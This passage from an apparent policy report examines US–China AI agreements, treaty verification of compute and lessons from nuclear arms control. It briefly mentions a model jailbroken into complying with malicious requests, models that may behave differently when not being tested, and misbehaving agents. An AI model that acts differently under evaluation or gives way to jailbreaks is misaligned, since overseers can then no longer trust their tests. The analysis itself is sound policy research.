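The two countries may also be in different positions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leader and a laggard who can each race or pause, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced. For some parameter values, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard prefers to race, because the leader's pause gives the laggard its best chance to overtake.

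Under their formulas, the difference can be large when the winner gets everything and relative strength largely decides who wins. If the two countries are level, each will honour a mutual pause when losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader would win 88% of the time, it will honour the pause even if catastrophe does it no harm beyond the lost victory, but the laggard's threshold rises to 3.6.

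One reason is that a pause in this model makes the contest safer but still leaves it with a winner, so a state that is behind expects to lose if it pauses. A ban with no end date would offer China more, since nobody would win while it lasted.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is growing. Much of their evidence is open letters, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This shows growing concern, but gives little indication of whether Trump or Xi shares it. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban.

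### Can negotiators define the line and catch cheats?

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which treaties once limited. A model's parameter count reveals little about its abilities, and a research programme that breaks a treaty can look just like one that obeys it. The problems with limits on compute and perplexity support this objection.

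Katzke and Futerman reply that negotiators do not have to define all dangerous AI. They draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but a project to build superintelligence might meet both, because it would need enormous data centres and no business would yet depend on the result.

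That reply was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Companies train models and serve customers in the same data centres, and they reach higher capabilities by improving products that people already use, so there may never be a separate superintelligence project for an inspector to find. Some other red lines are much easier to define, such as requiring a person to authorise every nuclear launch.

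Inspections thorough enough to expose cheating may also reveal secrets that help a rival in war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman respond that verification can be far from perfect when both sides fear a race. The second game partly supports them, because a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat was enough. But the required chance rises with the size of the prize, so the most important limits need the best verification, and whether any method is good enough is a technical question.

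### Talk but sign nothing

A week before the Beijing summit in May, R Street welcomed dialogue but opposed any formal limit. It fears that a party might put honest rivals at a disadvantage by cheating in secret, or by leaving openly after they have spent years planning around the treaty. R Street would still accept crisis channels and voluntary norms, because they do not hold American companies back.

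If a country can gain from cheating without being detected, R Street is right and an honest government should not sign. The argument is much weaker where cheating brings little advantage. A country gains almost nothing by secretly letting software launch its missiles, or by letting its companies publish a model that helps terrorists make a virus. R Street treats AI as one subject, so it rejects limits that countries have little reason to break along with those they would be tempted to break.

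Even with perfect inspections, there is a danger that either state could openly withdraw from the treaty. Long notice periods can reduce this danger, and each state can keep the ability to resume prohibited work quickly. But the faster both could resume, the less safety the agreement would provide.

### Build the lead first

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies should first secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. The company supports talks with Chinese safety experts but thinks they will go best if democracies are ahead. It also argues that a close race makes everyone less careful, because companies hurry their releases and governments hesitate to regulate.

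There is evidence that a Chinese lead would be less safe at present. Anthropic, which would profit from the policies it recommends, cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

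A lead in AI helps safety only if the leader uses it to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner hoped that Washington would "cash in" part of its lead for extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about the safety of superintelligence. They add that China might attack before it fell hopelessly behind, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. In the Roussel model, the lead that would let Washington pause comfortably would also give Beijing less reason to join in.

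Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden administration, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on safety in good faith unless the United States applies "maximum pressure" through export controls. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, McGuire would also accept "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" in return for constraints on China's.

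McGuire acknowledges that a deal would have some downside for the United States. Pressure might make China need an agreement more, but it would also strengthen the suspicion that safety is a pretext for keeping China behind. According to VOA, he thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

### Act in parallel without bargaining

Sheehan wants each country to reduce AI risks for its own security, and would have officials from both talk without bargaining. Sheehan thinks they can learn a lot even if they don't trust each other, since a detailed conversation soon reveals whether the other side has seriously thought about a risk. Sheehan would treat any binding agreement as a bonus. In a Brookings Institution article, MacCarthy and Schonander go further and say that the talks should not even aim for shared norms. They would consider red lines only after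 a long period of building confidence.

These writers also reject trading access to chips for safety promises. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Sheehan argues that safety work done as a grudging concession would fail anyway, because the problems are hard and keep changing.

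Parallel action suits measures that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as testing models for help with pathogens. It can also make a later agreement easier. In the first game, a government that learns how seriously its rival takes a danger may raise its estimate of the chance that the rival will hold back from 50% to 70%, which is enough to change its decision. In the second game, sharing information never makes restraint the better choice. Parallel action therefore can't deliver a long waiting period or a ban on superintelligence, because a country that adopted either alone would be at a disadvantage. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough.

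Chinese scholars who favour joint risk management hold a similar view but want more political cooperation. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries should see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposes examining those systems step by step to find red lines both sides could accept. An analysis from Fudan University likewise puts a shared understanding of bottom lines and continued talks ahead of quick breakthroughs.

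Sun acknowledges that distrust and the difficulty of verification leave little room for military transparency soon. Xiao Qian asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival but does not name any limit that China should accept on its own AI, though an American negotiator would want to hear one.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to enforce restraint without a treaty. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by striking data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. The idea resembles nuclear deterrence, except that the threat is to wreck a project before it succeeds.

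In the second game, sabotage has the same effect as early detection. If it returned a cheater to an even race at least one time in three, a state could not expect to gain by cheating. Sabotage also requires no signed agreement, so it avoids R Street's worry about an honest party restricting itself.

This calculation leaves out war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a project, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over work that looks harmless. They think a government might risk war if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. By then both sides would have little time to think. Katzke and Futerman add that leaders might be tempted to launch a limited strike because it seemed unlikely to start a full war.

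Sabotage would not remove the need for red lines either. A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it, so each government would have to say which projects it would attack and find out whether they existed. A written limit with inspections would serve both purposes at less risk. Wang himself, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Mutual sabotage would help prevent that loss of control only if it stopped everyone from building such a system.

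*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States make itself resilient to whatever advanced AI brings, as a safer fallback. This makes sense with or without an agreement, though it would help more against cyberattacks than against an AI system that nobody could control.

### Two countries or many

A deal between two countries should be faster to reach than a global one. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, estimates that only about two dozen organisations in the United States and China work at the frontier of AI. It argues that the two governments should act before the technology spreads to companies they cannot easily reach.

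Adding countries to the agreement also makes trust harder. If every country is 95% likely to comply, a government can be 95% confident of full compliance when it faces one rival, but only 63% confident (0.95 to the ninth power) when it faces nine. That is below the two-thirds that the first game requires. This calculation exaggerates the problem for superintelligence, because most countries don't have the chips to exploit a pause. It may not exaggerate the problem for biological weapons, since one careless country could release a dangerous open model to the whole world.

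However, the United States and China cannot claim to speak for every country. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) criticises Amodei's plan for a group of democracies to set the rules first. Many developing countries would have no say, although their weak hospitals and poor cyber defences make them among the most exposed to AI-enabled attacks. Ryan thinks such countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules they did not help to write. A US–China deal would include China, the coalition's main rival, but it would exclude even more countries than the coalition would.

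Ryan wants a UN process on verification, with the most exposed countries helping to set testing and reporting standards. The weakness of this proposal is that the UN moves slowly, as its divided votes in recent weeks showed. Ryan answers that if verification is difficult, governments should start early.

AI developers could also evade the rules by working in third countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could compete at the frontier today, but more could if training became cheaper. A bilateral limit on compute would also have to cover American and Chinese companies that rent data centres abroad, which would require the host countries' help.

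Whether the United States and China should agree first and bring in other countries later probably depends on the limit. The two could start with a cap on the largest training runs, because they own most of the computing power that such runs need. A rule against releasing models that help make biological weapons needs wide membership much sooner. Sun proposes that the two countries ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons and then take it to the UN. Sun insists that this would not create a "G2" in which two powers run the world, but other governments will judge that by whether they can change the text or only sign it.

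## How compliance could be verified

If a country could gain by breaking a limit, the other side has good reason to accept that limit only if it could detect a violation. Most verification proposals focus on chips because they are expensive, few companies can make them, and large numbers of them fill whole buildings. Data and algorithms matter as much but are harder to track because they fit on a drive.

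Inspectors have to establish that a country's declared chips did only permitted work and that it has no large undeclared cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that a country that cheats will choose whichever violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, the system as a whole would catch a cheating country only about 20% of the time.

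The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed an early design in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, developers would keep enough records for an inspector to retrace the training, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. Baker and colleagues expanded this approach into six "layers", each of which could in principle check a whole agreement: security features in chips, taps on the network, power sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined state can hide from them.

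### Counting the chips

Verification would start with each government declaring its large data centres and how many chips they contain. Inspectors would then visit to count the chips, compare serial numbers and look for hidden rooms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model.

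Inspectors can check whether the list is complete by tracing chips from the factories that make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the special memory these chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the chips. Inspectors could record each new AI chip at the factory, follow it to a data centre and include it in random checks until its owner scraps it. The Chinese factories that make Huawei's AI chips would also have to admit inspectors.

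Tracking AI chips works much better for new chips than for those already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but not closer. The method needs a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine, and it can't locate a chip that its owner has disconnected.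 Governments could try it first to enforce export controls, which would show how well it works before any treaty depended on it.

### Checking what the chips did

The most direct way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, along with the code and data it used since the last save.
2. It gives inspectors a hash of each saved file. A hash is a short string computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
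3. After the run, inspectors choose some of the intervals between saves at random.
4. Trusted chips start from the saved weights, repeat the training for each chosen interval and compare the result with the next save.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the training run. If the developer falsified 1% of the intervals, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). In a run with 10,000 intervals, that is 3% of the work. But a repeat rarely matches the original exactly because of rounding differences, so inspectors have to accept a close match, and a developer might be able to invent records that pass. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries as an open research problem. Repeating declared work also can't reveal training that the developer never declared.

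Inspectors could measure electricity use to detect undeclared training on known chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current during permitted activity, when the chip was running an existing model or sitting idle. Software then flagged current that differed from this pattern. The software had been given no examples of training, but it caught all 188 episodes hidden among the permitted activity, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

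The method depends on an uncontaminated reference recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at a level that 5% of the recording would exceed. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of that recording raised the threshold so far that the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign of a fault. An operator who knew when inspectors were recording could do this on purpose. The model tested was also tiny by current standards, at 168 million parameters, and nobody tailored their methods of hiding training to the detector. Although the false alarm rate was low, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for many chips raising the alarm together, which would probably happen in a large training run.

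Another option is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would do this, but it has not yet been built. The device sends inspectors only hashes of all the traffic. The inspectors can later demand the original data and check that it matches the hashes. The operator gets its own copy of whatever the inspectors receive, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaking out. The device also rewrites parts of the traffic where the operator could hide messages, such as arbitrary identification numbers and the exact timing of each packet.

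This would make it hard to send out the results of undeclared work, such as a secretly trained model, though guards would still have to prevent anyone from carrying a drive out of the building. It would not stop the work itself. Taps between the chips could reveal that work directly, but the most thorough versions would require companies to redesign the hardware that connects the chips.

The most complete record could come from the chips themselves. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved basic software, and that software could sign a record of every job. A stricter version would refuse to run jobs without a licence, so hidden chips would soon stop working. However, a government that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its possession and plenty of time to attack them. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in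 2020. Engineers usually can't repair flaws in a chip's circuits after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Each government would also have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies, such as Huawei and Nvidia. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues add that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They see more promise in separate devices, which can be simple enough for both countries to examine or build together.

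### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, not counting builders, electricians and suppliers. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular face-to-face meetings between inspectors and employees. If inspectors met everyone privately, a meeting would not mark anyone as an informer. Inspectors could also ask several employees the same questions and look for inconsistencies.

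Governments could set up whistleblower programmes quickly because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A state could restrict a secret project to a few loyal, closely watched people. An engineer in China who told foreign inspectors about such a project would take a grave personal risk, and an American who revealed a classified project could go to prison. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

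The embedded evaluators in Amodei's three-step plan would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, without waiting for someone to come forward. They would also report incidents and assess the company's training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has already committed to admitting them, and Amodei wants governments to require the same of its competitors. Ongoing access would be a big improvement on the investigation of OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI limited to seven set questions.

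Embedded evaluators could notice things that power sensors would miss, such as a team using a new model for research during a waiting period. They probably wouldn't learn about a secret government project at another site. Beijing would also have little reason to trust an American organisation's report on an American company, and Anthropic is unlikely to give a Chinese evaluator the same access as an employee. Embedding evaluators would therefore do more to help each government enforce the rules at home than to reassure its rival.

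### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

If a state hid a cluster of 10,000 chips similar to the H100, each chip would draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The cluster would draw 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. By the calculations in the draft superintelligence treaty, it would exceed the main training cap in little more than a day.

Visits to declared sites, repeated training runs, network taps and embedded evaluators would all miss an undeclared cluster of about 10,000 chips, which would have cost about $300 million. Chip records might not reveal it either, because about a million chips might remain untraced and the cluster would use only 1% of them.

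Satellites would probably find the building if the state made no effort to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten, who assume a slightly lower power draw, explain that such a cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. One image classifier they cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

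Power records are less conclusive. An electricity company would notice a steady load of 14 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which they could hardly count on if the state that built the cluster also owned the grid.

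The state could divide the chips among smaller sites. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings for sites that nobody has tried to disguise.

| Arrangement | Power per site | Satellite images | Power records | Documents and informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 10,000 chips | 14 MW | Work | Partly work | Work |
| 10 sites of 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Fail | Partly work | Partly work |
| 100 sites of 100 | 140 kW | Fail | Fail | Partly work |

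A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Between 10,000 and 30,000 known data centres use more than 100 kilowatts. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 100 to 300 extra sites to investigate.

Scattering the chips is risky for the cheat, because every extra site needs builders, electricians and a cover story. If each of 100 sites had an independent 3% chance of exposure in a year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was exposed. The real chances would not be independent, and local staff might not know what the machines were for, but scattering the chips probably hides them better from satellites than from informants. Training across many sites may also be slower, though Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that the slowdown will become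 small.

A state could hide an entire AI cluster in a mine and generate its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites and power records to fail to detect a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 chips and to work only partly against one of 100,000. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100 chips would need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Ground-vibration sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but they would have to be nearby.

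*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding even a 100,000-chip cluster under the sea is technically feasible, but repairs would be so difficult that it would make sense only for a state that cared more about secrecy than cost. An underground site would be much easier to maintain.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most undisguised sites with at least about 10,000 chips, but could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is far below that, so enforcing it would depend almost entirely on chip records and informants. US and Chinese intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but they are unlikely to disclose this ability.

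### Reassurance without giving away secrets

An inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival could also reveal secrets to that rival. To confirm how a company trained a model, inspectors need its code, data and weights. With a copy of the weights, China could run an American model without having paid to develop it.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard. The developer's own data centre would hash its files as it worked and pass the hashes to the other government. When inspectors wanted to check something, the developer would send the files to the neutral centre, where computers would confirm that they matched the hashes, run the agreed tests and release only the result.

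A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass. The neutral centre would therefore have to hide the test from the developer, as well as hiding the model from the inspectors.

Part of the technology for verifying compliance already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined inspected each other's code and ran it on private data without revealing that data. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden even while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

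Another safeguard is to limit how much information can leave the building. If only 1,000 bytes a day could get out, a model with a trillion bytes of weights would take 2.7 million years to leak. But a description of a clever training method might fit into a few hundred bytes, so the limit protects weights much better than ideas. Human inspectors could also leak ideas, because they can remember what they read. IFP suggests replacing them with AI inspectors that report only whether the rules were kept and then have their memories wiped. Given how often today's agents have misbehaved, it would be hard to convince both governments that such an inspector was reliable.

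The two governments would also have to agree on where to put the neutral centre, who would supply its chips and what would happen to the files if either government left the treaty.

### What is ready, and what it would cost

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They thought engineers might build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, but that adding new security features to AI chips would take several years. Whistleblower programmes and inspections could start almost at once.

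Serious work on technical verification has hardly begun. IFP reported this August that, even on optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on it. Money for research is a fairly small obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that demonstrating their network device would cost about as much as a few engineers' salaries for a few months, plus modest materials. IFP estimates that one advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal test cluster tens of millions, a small fraction of what AI companies spend on data centres. Deployment would cost far more, because the most precise monitoring might need a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

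There are a few early trials of verification technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out a tougher trial, in which a government-funded research institute hosts the equipment and attacks it according to a plan that Lucid does not review in advance. The testers publish the results, including failures. Both companies hope to build this technology, so independent results will matter more than their own descriptions. A broader design in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* has not yet been tested in a laboratory.

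IFP also wants a competition in which teams would receive small clusters, sign mock agreements and win prizes either for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else had cheated. Unlike Kimpson's experiment, this would test how well a method works against a clever opponent with a reason to beat it. Beijing could not be expected to trust the results unless Chinese teams took part or could at least attack the same equipment.

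### Which limits are easiest to check

Methods that work on data centres are of little use for weapons. The table compares the main proposals. Its ratings for autonomous weapons come from Harack and colleagues, and the others are judgements based on each method's strengths and weaknesses.

| Proposed limit | What a rival would have to establish | How checkable today | After several years of work |
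|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | No run above the cap, on declared or hidden chips | Large sites are visible, but not what they compute | Good for declared chips, weak for small hidden clusters |
| Waiting period | When training ended and which model does the company's research | Only through people inside the company | Fairly good for large-scale use, weak for a few chips |
| Model behaviour | How a model acts when nobody is testing it | Poor, except for open-weight models | Better access to models, but the tests may still mislead |
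| Autonomous weapons | Whether a person or software picks the target | Very limited | Limited |
| Nuclear command | Whether a person really makes the launch decision | Almost not at all | Almost not at all |

Verifying a waiting period takes more than checking dates, because the rule applies to how a company uses a model after training. Amodo suggests that companies could prove that a cluster runs only a particular approved model. Inspectors could then confirm that the company's main research cluster was still running the old model. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a small team could use the new model on a few machines without measurably changing the data centre's power use.

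Inspectors would need more than access to a model to verify its behaviour. Running the tests in a neutral data centre could prove that they had tested the right model, but the model might still behave differently outside the test.

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about verification, except when it comes to weapons. Inspectors who examined the software in one drone could not be sure that the rest of the fleet complied, or that the same drone would still comply after its next update. An army would also resist an inspection that could show an enemy how to defeat its drones.

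Limits on AI in nuclear command are even harder to verify, since a rival that understood a launch system well enough to check it might also learn how to disable it. Governments could publish their procedures or invite observers to an exercise, but neither would prove what would happen in a war. Weak verification matters less here because the temptation to cheat is small. The temptation is much greater for limits on AI development, where verification is also most likely to work.

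### Judging and answering a breach

A single alarm is usually weak evidence that a country is cheating. In a hypothetical case, inspectors think there is a 2% chance that a country is cheating, and their method flags 90% of cheating countries and 5% of honest ones. After one alarm, the chance that the country is cheating is only 27%. If a second, independent method with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 87%. Several imperfect methods together can therefore justify a response when one alone could not.

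Baker and colleagues recommend responding to suspected violations in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate and, if doubts remained, demand more intrusive checks. After that, they could impose partial penalties or require the country to switch off the cluster temporarily. Switching off a cluster is a useful middle step because it stops the suspected violation without requiring anyone to admit guilt, and inspectors can easily confirm that the power is off.

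A government that refuses an inspection, saying it must protect a military secret, might be telling the truth or hiding a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest treating the refusal itself as a procedural breach and presuming that the government is hiding something worse. This is harsh but probably necessary, since otherwise any country could defeat the system by refusing to cooperate. A treaty could make the rule fairer by offering another way to settle the doubt, such as a test in the neutral data centre.

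The two governments would also have to decide whether a company had broken the rules on its own or with official backing. Baker and colleagues would require each government to report violations on its territory and would treat silence as a possible sign of complicity, because a government would normally learn of a violation before foreign inspectors did. That inference could be unfair in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where Washington would have depended on OpenAI for the facts.

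Who makes the final judgement on compliance also matters. An international agency would seem more impartial than a rival government, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence services. If the evidence came from an American spy, the US government might not want to show it to anyone. If the agreement included vetoes like those in the draft superintelligence treaty, each government would probably end up acting on its own evidence in a serious dispute.

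Penalties for a proven breach could include sanctions, tighter export controls and the loss of any shared benefits. The other side could also stop complying, which requires no international approval but brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues also list cyberattacks and military strikes as options. Most of these measures would hurt both countries, so they work best as threats that neither has to carry out.

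None of these penalties would undo a finished training run. The hidden cluster in the example could train a forbidden model long before inspectors found the building, and the state could copy the weights onto a few drives. Amodo's list of technologies includes ways to prove that a machine's memory is empty, but it is impossible to prove that no copy exists elsewhere. A treaty would therefore need rules for what happens after a country has successfully cheated. For example, it might allow the other country to train a model of the same size under inspection, which would remove the cheater's advantage but create a second dangerous model.

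## What earlier arms control shows

No governments have yet agreed to a limit on AI and verified that it held, so the best evidence on whether one could work comes from arms control agreements, mostly nuclear ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. It finds only two major agreements with such requirements for all other weapons since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

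### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed international control before anyone else could build them. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan, under which an international authority would have had a worldwide monopoly on the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The authority would therefore have run the key facilities itself and relied less on inspecting other people's. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan at the UN, added that violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

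Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and only then discuss how to check the ban. Neither side changed its position. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the vote had no practical effect.

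Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, notes that he launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. In the autumn of 1946 a scientific adviser warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin then told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and his diplomats added inspection bodies to their proposal. The bomb programme continued, and the Soviet Union carried out its first test in 1949. A leader's public support for control is therefore poor evidence of what that leader will accept, and the same is true of both presidents' statements about AI.

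*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Soviet Union refused the plan when it was three years from a bomb. China is less than a year behind in AI on most estimates, so it has even less reason to accept such a proposal. The draft superintelligence agreement gives both countries a veto, which avoids one of the Baruch Plan's mistakes but leaves no reliable way to punish either country.

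### Counting battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which anyone could count. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of them and Japan 315,000, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. France and Italy accepted lower totals.

The treaty had no inspectors and did not need them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would reveal any serious cheating in time for rivals to respond. The British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary". The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft but never agreed on any. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on aircraft, and Britain did not want inspectors to discover how low its stocks of war material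 had fallen.

The limits on battleships held for more than a decade, but the navies began competing in ships that the treaty restricted less. They built heavy cruisers up to the maximum permitted size until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those too. Kaplan expects a cap on the first stage of AI training to shift competition similarly.

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. R Street puts too much blame on the treaty when it cites this as a case of an agreement that favoured the country willing to abandon it. Japan had to give two years' notice, which gave the other parties time to respond, and the United States had not built all the ships the treaty allowed.

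### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but nobody inspects the parties. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments had no right to inspect the site. They learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

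This history gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, many times the number who work on a frontier model, yet outsiders lacked proof of it for about 15 years. Some of the experts who met in London wanted to extend the convention to AI. That would provide a clear prohibition but no way to check compliance. Governments spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories.

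The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention did less damage to the countries that complied than one might expect. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little military use for them, so it gave up almost nothing by complying with the convention. Complying alone with a ban on something both sides badly wanted would have been much more dangerous.

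### Inspectors at the missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can accept very intrusive inspection. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could make up to 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, besides visits to watch missiles being destroyed. It could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories.

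Coe and Vaynman describe how the two sides reached agreement. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss, so a ban needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive plants either.

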